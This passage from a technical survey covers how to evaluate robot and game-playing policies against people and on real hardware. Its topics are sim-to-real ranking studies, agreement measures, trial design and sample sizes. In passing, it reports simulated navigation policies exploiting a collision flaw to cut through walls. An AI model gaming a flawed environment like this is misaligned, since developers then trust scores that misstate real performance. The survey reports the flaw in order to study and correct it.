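Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation a measure accounts for, so even the best of these accounts for only about 5%. The two agents with the highest cross-play scores across algorithms, 16.4 and 16.1, received low ratings. Although 241 people took part, each AI-only measure has only one value per agent, so at most seven values in this table. The experiment is strong evidence that these scores poorly predict how people will rate a partner, but weak evidence about which score predicts best.

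People seemed to react strongly to obvious blunders, such as discarding a card that the agent knew it could play. Siu and colleagues estimate that one more such discard per hundred moves lowers the teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35, but this is an extrapolation, since the agents' rates ranged only from 0 to 0.5 per hundred. A tester can count these blunders without recruiting anyone.

Even a policy that people rate poorly may help them win. To find out whether proxies predict human scores, testers have to pair the same policies with both proxies and people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) did this in Overcooked with human proxies and 40 people. Its method, which exposes an agent to varied and imperfect partners, did well with both, although scores with people were generally lower than scores between AI agents. Like the earlier Overcooked studies, it was designed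 to show that a new method works, so it tests whether the best method also works with people more than it measures how closely the two sets of scores agree.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes a study designed to make that comparison directly. A person and an agent land a spacecraft together, one working the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated partners learn to play under human-like limits rather than by cloning human play. They have a delay of roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds between seeing and acting, and they can't detect small changes in speed or tilt. Early results suggest that they play more like people than unrestricted agents do. The human study will rank the same training methods that the team has already ranked by cross-play, so it can show whether the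 two rankings disagree.

Until more results of this kind exist, a tester can make a proxy score more credible by fitting two proxies to different groups of players and reporting their scores separately. Testing a few of the policies with people, including at least one that the proxies rate badly, would show whether the proxies rate the weaker policies wrongly as well as the top one.

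## Measuring whether simulated rankings hold on real robots

Researchers can test whether a simulator ranks policies correctly by running the same policies on matched tasks in simulation and in reality, which is called *paired evaluation*. Most of the published evidence comes from robots that drive through rooms or move objects on a table, and the results vary widely. In *AnyRank* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from −0.55 to 0.997 across six robot-arm tasks from the Toyota Research Institute.

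### Running a paired evaluation

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) tested whether Habitat, a simulator that hosted a 2019 contest for navigation programs, ranked such programs in the same order as tests on a real robot would. Later studies have largely followed its procedure.

1. **Choose the policies.** The team trained nine, varying the type of camera input and the simulator settings so that some would do well and others badly. A set of equally good policies can't reveal whether a simulator ranks correctly.
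2. **Match the tasks.** The researchers arranged cardboard boxes in a 6.5-by-10-metre room in three ways and scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes. The robot had to drive between five points, with the same starting positions, directions and goals in the room and in the scan.
3. **Run both.** The same code controlled the simulated robot and the real one. Each policy made each of the 15 trips three times in both worlds, for a total of 810 runs. The real half took 40.5 hours, and the simulated half took less than a minute.
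4. **Compare.** Each policy has a simulated score and a real one, and the researchers calculate how closely the two sets agree.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose that five policies control a robot that returns table-tennis balls from a launcher. These invented figures are the percentages of balls returned.

| Policy | In simulation | On the real robot | Simulated rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
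| A | 90 | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 60 | 35 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The *Pearson correlation* measures how close the scores come to lying on a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1. If s is a policy's simulated score, t is its real score, and s̄ and t̄ are the averages, then

r = Σ(s − s̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²)

The averages are 70 and 40. The top of the fraction is 20 × 10 + 10 × 30 + 0 + (−10) × (−5) + (−20) × (−35) = 1,250. The two sums of squares are 1,000 and 2,250, so r = 1,250/√(1,000 × 2,250) = 1,250/1,500 = 0.83.

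The *Spearman correlation* uses only the ranks. If no policies tie, and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks, then for n policies

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A and B have each moved one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Spearman's correlation gives the same penalty for swapping any two neighbouring policies, even if they are almost equally good. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) therefore introduced the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. For each policy, MMRV finds the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest real performance difference among those pairs. It then averages these differences over all the policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0. If the simulator swaps only A and B out of five policies, and they differ by 0.20 in reality, the MMRV is (0.20 + 0.20 +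 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.08.

If policy A had returned 68% of real balls instead of 50%, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.9, but the MMRV would fall to 0.008 because the two misranked policies, A and B, would have nearly equal real return rates. The Pearson correlation would rise to 0.95.

Anyone who used this simulator to choose a policy would pick A, which returns 20 fewer real balls per hundred than B, even though all three results in the original table look respectable. The simulator also overstates every policy's score by 10 to 45 points. The three measures don't capture this error, since subtracting 30 from every simulated score would leave them unchanged.

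### Navigation: from 0.18 to 0.844

With the contest's settings, Kadian and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of only 0.18 between simulated and real success rates. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in Habitat, but their real success rates varied widely. A score that also rewarded short routes had a correlation of 0.603, but it put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

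One cause was a flaw in how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the program measured the distance travelled as a straight line, even if that line went through the wall. Policies learned to take shortcuts this way. The real robot stopped when it touched an obstacle.

The team then tried Habitat with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Agreement was best with sliding off and no movement error, where the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell to five.

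These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the settings that maximised agreement on the same nine policies it then reported. Choosing the best of many simulated policies creates the same kind of bias. Switching off sliding has a good physical justification, so its benefit would probably carry over to other policies. Setting movement error to zero lacks such a justification, because real wheels are never perfectly accurate, and the researchers suspected that their model of the error was wrong. The sample is also small. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.844 across nine policies is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97.

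### SIMPLER and its re-test

Robot arms are harder to simulate because they have to grip and push things. Li and colleagues built simulated scenes called SIMPLER to test policies trained on recordings of real robots. They fitted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to recordings of the real arm. They also placed a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and matched the colours and textures of the objects and the arm to the real ones.

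Simulated and real results agreed strongly across about 1,500 paired trials. For six policies on one type of robot, the Pearson correlation averaged 0.924 over three groups of tasks, and the MMRV averaged 0.056. Ranking the policies by how accurately they predicted recorded human demonstrations, which takes less work and needs no simulator, gave a correlation of only 0.308.

The team also used simulation to make a prediction before running the real test. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the look of the robot's arm, succeeding 0% of the time with the original colouring and 29.3% with one of the adjusted versions. The policy RT-1-X was less sensitive. When the researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again affected more. This is better evidence than a correlation from settings that someone could have adjusted afterwards, although it covers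 only two policies.

SIMPLER did much worse in a larger comparison from June 2026. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested five recent vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers set up nine tabletop tasks on real robots and in three simulators, then changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled. They ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The table gives Spearman correlations between the simulated and real rankings.

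| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Unseen objects | Average | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.40 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER has no test with unseen objects, and it lacked the two of the nine tasks that involved rotating something. The missing unseen-object column doesn't explain its low average, since REALM still averages 0.70 and VLA-Arena 0.60 over the other three columns. The researchers blame the realism of the simulators. To rule out mismatched objects as the cause, they replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other foods, and the policies ranked in the same order. That test covers one task in one simulator, so it supports their explanation only weakly.

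*POLARIS*, by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, gives a more specific reason. A photograph pasted behind the scene works only if the camera stays still, but most recent policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm.

The choice of policies probably matters too. The six policies in SIMPLER's original test included a version of one model from the very start of its training, and almost any simulator will rank such a policy below a finished one. The 2026 comparison used only finished models. *AnyRank* reports a high correlation between earlier scores and real results for seven policies from RoboArena, a benchmark of tests on real robots, when a weak policy, PG-Bin, was included. But the earlier scores, whether from a few real trials or from a simulator, were a poor guide to the order of the other six.

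The simulators differ less when the aim is only to find the best policy. REALM and VLA-Arena both ranked the model π0.5 first for all four kinds of change, and it was the best on the real robots for three of them. Always guessing π0.5 would have done as well as either simulator. SIMPLER identified the best policy in two of three cases.

A policy can also fail for different reasons in simulation than on real robots. On the real robots, unseen objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout. REALM reproduced that order, but in VLA-Arena a new layout hurt performance far more than a new object did, so developers who relied on VLA-Arena might have worked on the wrong weakness.

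### Adapting policies to the simulator

Jain and colleagues' POLARIS turns a two-to-five-minute video of a room into a simulated scene made of many small coloured discs, which a computer can draw from any angle, including the wrist camera's. The team tested five policies in six scenes, with 20 real trials per policy in each scene (600 in total) and more than 93,000 simulated trials. The average Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.83, and it stayed at 0.76 or above when they varied the simulated friction and mass by up to 20%.

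These results depended on briefly training each policy, before the simulated tests, on about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes. The real robots ran the original policies. Without the extra training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, but too much training also lowered it. The June 2026 comparison showed the same pattern in REALM. Training on a few simulated examples raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Overall agreement was best with ten examples per task, and twenty made some measures worse than no training.

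The extra training is reasonable because a policy that has seen only real images may fail in simulation just because the pictures look slightly strange, even if it handles real objects well. But researchers can also adjust the amount of training until the simulated and real scores agree, so a team that wants to use the method on new policies should set the amount beforehand.

In the same study, scores on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, showed little relation to real performance. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, but on the real robots they ranged from poor to very good. Like Habitat with its 2019 settings, LIBERO was too easy to show which policies were better.

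Other researchers have replaced the physics engine with a network that predicts the next camera image from the current image and the robot's action. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that such a simulator ranked eight policies much as RoboArena's real trials did, and that the correlation rose as the trials covered more varied places and tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong positive correlations on four tasks, but its comparison included unfinished versions of the four policies, which are easier to tell apart. Jain and colleagues had less success with Ctrl-World, an open video model. It often generated false outcomes when the robot touched an object, and its MMRV was 0.23.

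### How little five policies can establish

Many of these studies compare about five policies, which can be ranked in 120 orders. One order matches the real ranking exactly, and four others differ from it by one swap of neighbours, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9. A simulator that ordered the policies at random would therefore score 0.9 or more in 5 of the 120 cases and −0.9 or less in another 5. This gives a two-sided probability of 10/120, or 8.3%, so a correlation of 0.9 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A random ordering would score at least 0.7, REALM's average, about 12% of the time (14/120).

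Averaging over four kinds of change adds some evidence, but much less than four separate experiments would, because all four use the same five policies. With eight policies, a correlation of 0.9 or more in either direction would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so adding a few policies helps a great deal.

The Pearson correlation has the same weakness. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.83 from five policies is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.99. POLARIS's average over six scenes is more reliable. However, its published error ranges come from resampling the trials, so they account for chance in the trials but not in which five policies the team chose.

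Real results are also noisy. Suppose one policy truly succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and each gets 20 real trials. The worse policy will come out ahead about one time in five, and a simulator that ranked them correctly will then look wrong. The June 2026 comparison used only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and change. REALM's one mistake for layout was to swap two policies whose real success rates differed by just 2 percentage points, and there were too few trials to tell which was better.

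*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared only two policies, in nine combinations of scene and task. The simulated ranking matched the real one in eight. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, close enough that their order could easily have been luck, but the simulated rates were 37.5% and 73.75%. The simulator greatly overrated the second policy, so counting this case as one wrong ranking understates the error.

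Researchers can make a paired test more convincing by including more policies, leaving out obviously weak ones or reporting results without them, and choosing the simulator's settings before seeing the real scores. They can also combine simulated and real trials in one estimate of a policy's success rate, but that still depends on how well the simulated and real results agree.

### Good rankings and poor transfer

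The SIMPLER, REALM and POLARIS tests used simulators mainly to evaluate policies that had been trained mostly on data from real robots. They therefore don't directly measure whether a policy trained in simulation, as game and sports strategies usually are, will work on a real robot.

In the 2023 paper *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues compared five networks that convert camera images into numbers a policy can use. They spent over 110 hours testing policies built on these networks with three kinds of robot. For four tasks, they trained one set of policies on simulated demonstrations and tested it in simulation, then trained a matching set on real demonstrations and tested it on the real robots. The correlation between the two sets of results is 0.929 in the paper's introduction and 0.895 in its analysis.

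That figure pools all four tasks, some of which were much easier than others both in simulation and on the real robot. Whichever network was used, reaching for a point succeeded at least 80% of the time and pushing a cube less than half the time. Much of the agreement comes from this difference in difficulty. Within single tasks, the published success rates give Pearson correlations between 0.66 and 0.79. That is still useful agreement, and far better than the correlation of −0.475 between the real results and an existing simulated benchmark that the team had not matched to the real set-up.

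The researchers then put the simulation-trained policies on the real robots. The ranges in the table cover the five networks.

| Task | Trained and tested in simulation | Same policies on the real robot | Trained and tested on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 80–97% | 0% | 80–100% |
| Pick up a bottle | 70–87% | 0% | 43–87% |
| Open a drawer | 37–57% | 10–27% | 27–67% |
| Push a cube | 31–44% | 2–11% | 34–46% |
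| Drive to a place shown in a photo | 25–61% | 20–90% | – |

A policy trained on real data and one trained in simulation both scored 97% for reaching in the simulator, but in the real world the first succeeded and the second failed completely. The researchers could use the simulator to compare the networks, but not to predict whether a particular simulation-trained policy would work on a real robot.

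Only the driving task transferred well. The driving policies were trained by reinforcement learning in 800 scanned homes, while the policies for the other tasks copied between 30 and 150 demonstrations, so the wider training may explain the difference. Even the driving policies had real success rates near zero until the team matched the simulated camera's field of view to the real camera's.

Transfer from simulation to real robots can fail for some policies but not others, which can reverse their ranking. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) had robots look for a sofa, a toilet or another common object in an unfamiliar home. They first tested four versions of a policy that maps camera images directly to movements.

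| Version | Simulated benchmark | Real home (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: simulated camera settings, image recognition trained in simulation | 77% | 0% |
| 2: as 1, with the real robot's camera settings | 71% | 0% |
| 3: as 2, with image recognition trained on real photos | 61% | 10% |
| 4: as 3, without reinforcement learning | 48% | 30% |

The simulated ranking is almost exactly the reverse of the real one, with a Spearman correlation of −0.95. Ten trials are too few to establish any single difference, but the reversal has a plausible explanation. Image recognition trained on simulated images helped in simulation but did badly on real photographs, and the researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had fitted the policy to quirks of the simulator.

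The team then tested version 4 in six real homes over 60 trials, and it succeeded 23% of the time. A policy that first maps the rooms and then uses learning to choose where to search succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 81% in simulation. A similar policy that instead explores the nearest unknown area succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 78% in simulation. The map looks much the same in a scan as in a real home, so errors in the simulated images affected these two policies much less.

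The paper's headline result is that direct image-to-movement learning fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in reality. But 77% is version 1's simulated score, and the version tested in the six homes had scored 48% in simulation. That version therefore fell by about 25 points, which is still a large drop. Version 1 is more worrying, because a team that trusted the simulator would have chosen it.

A policy can score similarly in simulation and on a real robot but fail for different reasons. The map-building policy's simulated failures came mostly from flaws in the scans, such as objects too distorted to recognise. On the real robot, five of its six failures came from the depth sensor, which the simulator had treated as perfect. A developer who worked through the simulated failures would mostly have fixed problems that the real robot didn't have.

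Transfer has improved since then. The five policies that kept their simulated order in *SO-101 Bench* had no training data from the real arm they ran on. Another system, MolmoB0T, trained without real demonstrations and succeeded in 79.2% of real pick-and-place trials. In *SO-101 Bench*, though, the best policy succeeded in 29 of 45 real trials and a close competitor in 24 of 45. The 95% range for the benchmark's MMRV is 0 to 0.169, so serious ranking errors remain possible.

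### No opponent on the other side

None of these studies has a human opponent. The robots deal with walls, drawers and cups, which don't adapt to beat the robot, so the results cover the sim-to-real gap but not the sim-to-human gap. The Overcooked and Hanabi experiments come closer, because researchers paired several agents with both simulated partners and people, but those games are cooperative and have no physical side.

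Matching real trials to simulated ones would be harder with an opponent. In the navigation study, every trip began and ended at the same points in simulation and in reality, whereas in table tennis an experimenter could match only the opening serve. Because people adjust their shots to the robot, the real and simulated rallies would soon differ even if the simulated physics were perfect. The comparison would have to use averages over many points and several people, with players of similar skill for each policy. The players would also get used to the robot, so the order in which they faced the policies could affect the ranking.

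## Planning a trial against people or on real equipment

Choices the experimenter makes before anyone plays can change the result of a trial against people by more than the effect the trial is meant to detect.

### Choosing and recruiting the players

A claim that a strategy beats people can't be tested until it specifies which people. Suppose a table-tennis robot wins 90% of its matches against beginners, 50% against intermediate players and 10% against advanced players. If half the participants are beginners, 30% are intermediate and 20% are advanced, it wins 62% overall. If the shares of beginners and advanced players are swapped, it wins 38%. An overall win rate therefore means little unless the mix of players is also reported, and it is safer to report each group separately.

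*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) describes a trial in which 29 people played the robot. The researchers recruited adults locally, including from a table-tennis club, and excluded members of their own team. They graded the volunteers' skill in a preliminary study, then invited back players at a range of levels, from beginner to "advanced+". Grading first is important because grades given afterwards could depend on who had lost to the robot.

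Volunteers may also differ from the people the claim is about. Someone who answers an advertisement to play a robot may be unusually curious. A professional with nothing at stake may experiment instead of trying to win, as some players did in the Overcooked study by Carroll's team. A prize for winning makes such experimenting less likely.

### First meetings, rematches and what players know

A player who knows the robot well can make it look better than it is. *Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Table Tennis* (2020) first tested its robot with one person who was very familiar with its behaviour, then with three members of a local club who were asked to play cooperatively. The robot performed worse when the club players tried new strokes or placed the ball in new spots.

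In a competitive match, familiarity with the policy usually helps the person, as it helped Pelrine beat superhuman Go programs after he studied the ring attacker's games. A trial that gives each person one match measures how the policy does against people who have never played it. To test whether people can learn to beat it, the same people have to play it again, ideally with access to recordings of their earlier matches. The experimenter should fix the number of matches and the amount of practice, and report results by match number, since an average over five matches can hide that the policy won the first and lost the fifth.

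People also play differently depending on who they think the opponent is. In a "beauty contest" game, each player names a number, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. A low number suggests that the player expects the others to reason carefully. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

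Telling people that they face a machine can strongly affect how they behave. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, found that bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people didn't know they were bots. Those who knew stayed biased against them even after the bots had repeatedly cooperated. Disclosure seemed to matter less in an experiment by Hedden and Zhang, where everyone played a computer but the researchers told some participants that their opponent was human. According to *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (2016), the two groups made similar decisions, and only about 10% of participants suspected a computer. Disclosure may matter more when people have to decide whether to trust a partner than when they only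 have to work out a good move, but two experiments can't establish that.

Whether to tell participants that they face a machine is mainly a question for online trials, because people can see that a physical robot is a machine. In an online trial, what participants are told should match the conditions the claim covers. If people will know that they face a machine once the policy is in use, participants should know it in the trial.

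### Rules, handicaps and decisions made in advance

Departing from the normal rules favours one side. Suppose two equal table-tennis players each win 55% of the points they serve. If one serves every point, perhaps because the other is a robot that can't serve, the server wins 55% of all points instead of 50%. Under the approximation that Martín and colleagues use for match win rates, that means winning about 82% of matches over five games. Restrictions on spin, a slower ball or a smaller target area can matter as much. For a program, the equivalent settings are its computing power and time per move, and the trial should use the values the claim refers to.

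An experimenter can bias a trial by waiting until after seeing results to choose the version of the policy, the number of players and matches, the main measure, the reasons for excluding a match or the method of analysis. Exclusions alone can determine whether a result is statistically significant. In the Overcooked study, the lead over the self-play agent was significant only when the team left out 41 games.

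The experimenter also has to decide when to stop. When there is no real difference, someone who checks the results at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first one that passes a 5% significance test, will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time. Sequential tests allow repeated checks without raising the false positive rate, because they require stronger evidence at each check. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, notes that a sequential test on a graded score can reach a decision in a fraction of the planned trials. A team that stops early must report a confidence interval designed for the sequential test, because the ordinary one is no longer valid.

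In trials on equipment without an opponent, a robot's motors warm up, its batteries run down and the lighting changes, so testing policy A in the morning and policy B in the afternoon can create a difference between their results. Alternating the policies in random order prevents this. Whoever judges success should not know which policy is running. RoboArena, which compares robot policies at seven institutions, works this way, although the review criticises it for not publishing confidence intervals or the number of trials per policy.

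### How many matches

Suppose a policy wins 7 of 10 matches against 10 different people. The *Wilson interval* contains every true win rate p that is reasonably compatible with this result. A rate counts as compatible if the observed rate p̂ is no more than z standard errors away from it:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of matches, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for p gives the two ends:

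[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.7 and n = 10, the part before the ± is 0.7 + 0.192 = 0.892. The part after it is 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096) = 0.343, and the denominator is 1.384. The interval runs from 0.549/1.384 = 40% to 1.235/1.384 = 89%, so the policy could be worse than its opponents or far better.

A simpler formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unreliable for extreme results. For 10 wins out of 10 it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the policy never loses. The Wilson interval is 72% to 100%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists this interval in a table covering every possible result of ten trials. For Ace's eight wins against nine professionals, the Wilson interval is 57% to 98%.

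To plan a trial, the experimenter works backwards from the smallest difference worth detecting. A two-sided 5% test rejects a win rate of 50% when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors away from it. If the true rate is 60%, the trial should have a good chance, usually 80%, of crossing that line. This requires the line to lie at least 0.84 standard errors below 60%, which gives

n = [(1.96√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

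| True win rate | Independent matches needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many matches, so small trials can confirm that a policy is dominant but can rarely show that it is slightly better than its opponents.

Comparing two policies takes even more trials, because both win rates are uncertain. Telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, according to *Physical AI*. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 runs per task to resolve differences of less than 10 percentage points, but with 100 runs per policy, a test would detect the difference between 60% and 70% only about a third of the time. Robot trials are often much smaller. In a worked example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), policy A succeeded in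 15 of 18 attempts and policy B in 11 of 17. Despite this gap of almost 19 points, the calculation gives an 11% probability that B is better.

### Thirty matches against six people

The figure of 194 assumes that all matches are independent, as they would be if each were against a different, randomly chosen person. Matches against the same person are not independent, because that person's skill and style affect all of them.

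Suppose a policy plays five matches against each of six people. It beats three of them 5–0 and one 4–1, and loses to the other two 1–4, for a total of 21 wins in 30 matches, or 70%. If the 30 matches are treated as independent, the Wilson interval is 52% to 83%, which would suggest that the policy beats the average player.

To allow for the repeated opponents, the experimenter can treat the win rates against the six people as the data: 100%, 100%, 100%, 80%, 20% and 20%. The mean is still 70%, but the standard deviation is 39.5 points, so the standard error of the mean is 39.5/√6 = 16.1 points. With only six values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57 instead of 1.96. The interval is 70 ± 41 points, or from 29% up to the maximum of 100%. The policy won only 20% of the time against two of the people, and a sample of six is too small to show how common such players are.

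A planner can estimate the loss of information in advance. If K people play m matches each, the trial is worth roughly

Km / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent matches, where c is the share of the variation in match results that comes from differences between people. Suppose the policy's chance of winning averages 60% and varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then c is 0.2²/(0.6 × 0.4) = 1/6. Forty people who play five matches each provide 200 matches, but these are worth only 120 independent ones. Reaching 194 takes 65 people at five matches each. However many matches each person plays, the total can't exceed K/c, which is 6K here, so a trial with fewer than 33 people can never reach 194.

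Counting points instead of matches makes it easier to overstate a trial's precision. If ten people each play 100 points against a robot, the robot's share of the 1,000 points would have a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points if the points were independent. But if that share varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the correct margin is 6.7. This problem remains even if points are almost independent once the two players are known, as in professional tennis, because the extra uncertainty comes from which people took part.

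Larger trials can use a mixed-effects model, which estimates both the policy's average win rate and the variation between people, or a bootstrap that resamples people, keeping each person's matches together. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may also be correlated, because they share a set-up or an operator or because the robot has been running continuously. Twenty throws made after one camera calibration all share its error, so it is better to spread them over several days and calibrations.

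### Stretching a few real trials with many simulated ones

Simulation can reduce the number of real matches needed without assuming that the simulator is accurate. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of real trials, a simulated version of each, and many extra simulated trials.

Suppose a robot plays 40 real matches against 40 people and wins 55%. Before each match, the researchers simulate it with a model of that person, and the robot wins 75% of these 40 simulated matches. They then simulate 10,000 more matches against models of other people from the same population, and the robot wins 80%. The estimate of its real win rate is the large simulated average plus the average real-minus-simulated difference:

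80% + (55% − 75%) = 60%

The simulator overestimated the robot's performance by 20 percentage points on the matches where the researchers could check it, so they subtract that amount from its estimate. The corrected estimate is still higher than the real 55% because the 40 people were tougher opponents than average. The simulated robot also did worse against them than against the wider population.

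In symbols, Y is a real result, f is the simulated result for the same match, n is the number of real matches and N is the number of extra simulated ones. The estimate is

θ̂ = (average of f over the N extra matches) + (average of Y − f over the n paired matches)

It is correct on average however bad the simulator is, because any bias appears in both terms and cancels. A bad simulator only makes it less precise. Its variance is

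Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

With unlimited simulation, the first term vanishes. If real results Y and simulated results f have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, then Var(Y − f) = 2σ²(1 − ρ). Real trials alone give a variance of σ²/n, so adding simulation multiplies the number of real trials needed by 2(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8 the factor is 0.4, so researchers need 60% fewer real trials. At 0.5 the factor is 1 and simulation saves no trials. Below 0.5 simulation adds more noise than it removes, so researchers would do better to ignore it.

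Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduced this problem by giving the simulation a weight λ:

θ̂ = (average of Y) + λ × [(average of f over the N extra matches) − (average of f over the n paired matches)]

At λ = 1 this is the unweighted method, and at λ = 0 it ignores simulation. With λ = 0.5, the example gives 55 + 0.5 × (80 − 75) = 57.5%. The best weight is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)]

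With this weight and unlimited simulation, the number of real trials needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives this as a rule of thumb for planning. The table applies both factors to the 194 matches needed to tell a 60% win rate from 50%.

| Correlation between real and simulated results | Real matches, unweighted | Real matches, best weight |
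|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 39 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 194 | 146 |
| 0.3 | 272 | 177 |
| 0 | 388 | 194 |

The best weight has to be estimated, and estimating it from a few real trials adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the weighted method beats real trials alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 real trials. Using the same trials to choose the weight and calculate the margin of error also tends to make that margin too small. The usual remedy is to choose the weight on one half of the trials and apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. This raises the threshold for 20 trials to 0.35.

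### Why match results are hard to predict

The correlation in these formulas is between the real and simulated results of individual trials of one policy. The studies of simulated rankings instead report the correlation between the average real and simulated scores of several policies, which can be high even when the simulator predicts individual trials poorly.

The results of individual matches are particularly hard to predict. If a policy wins half its matches both in simulation and in reality, a correlation of 0.8 means that the two results agree in 90% of matches. Luck makes that much agreement unlikely even with a perfect opponent model. Suppose the simulator used the policy's exact chance of beating each person, and these chances averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between these chances and the actual results would be only 0.41, and the weighted method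 would reduce the number of real matches needed by only a sixth.

A finer measure would save many more real matches. If the trial recorded the robot's share of the points in a 100-point match, and the true share varied between people with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a perfect simulator's predictions would have a correlation of 0.85 with the results and save almost three-quarters of the real matches. But the trial would then support a claim about points, and a claim about matches would require a further calculation.

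### SureSim and later tests

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the unweighted method to a robot arm that picks up objects, and called their system SureSim. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and was tested on other objects. Each real score was the average of five attempts, with partial credit for a grasp that didn't lead to a successful placement. The matching simulated score averaged 100 attempts from slightly different starting positions, which reduced random variation.

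With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method saved over 25% of the real tests it would have taken to get an interval that narrow from real tests alone. The researchers then tested π0, a general-purpose policy, with 60 pairs and about 2,100 extra simulated objects.

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
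|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The variances suggest larger savings, about 48% in the first test and 35% in the second. SureSim achieves less partly because its intervals are guaranteed to hold for small samples without assuming a normal distribution, which makes them wider. In the last test, the researchers left out the hardest starting position, and π0's average real score rose to 0.98. The scores then varied so little that the simulator had almost nothing to predict, so using the real trials alone worked better.

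These savings are good evidence that the method can work with an imperfect simulator. However, the test only approximated one of the method's conditions, because the extra simulated objects came from a public library, not from the collection of real ones. In the test with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.825 on the real objects, 0.820 on their simulated copies and 0.772 on the library objects, so the method lowers the estimate to about 0.78. If the library objects were harder to pick up on the whole, this adjustment corrects for a difference unrelated to the real objects.

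*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) checked the method against a much larger real test. For each of two policies, it ran 300 real trials as a reference, then three separate sets of 20 real trials. It paired each set with simulated copies and combined it with 1,000 simulated trials. The platform drew object positions at random beforehand so that testers couldn't choose easy ones.
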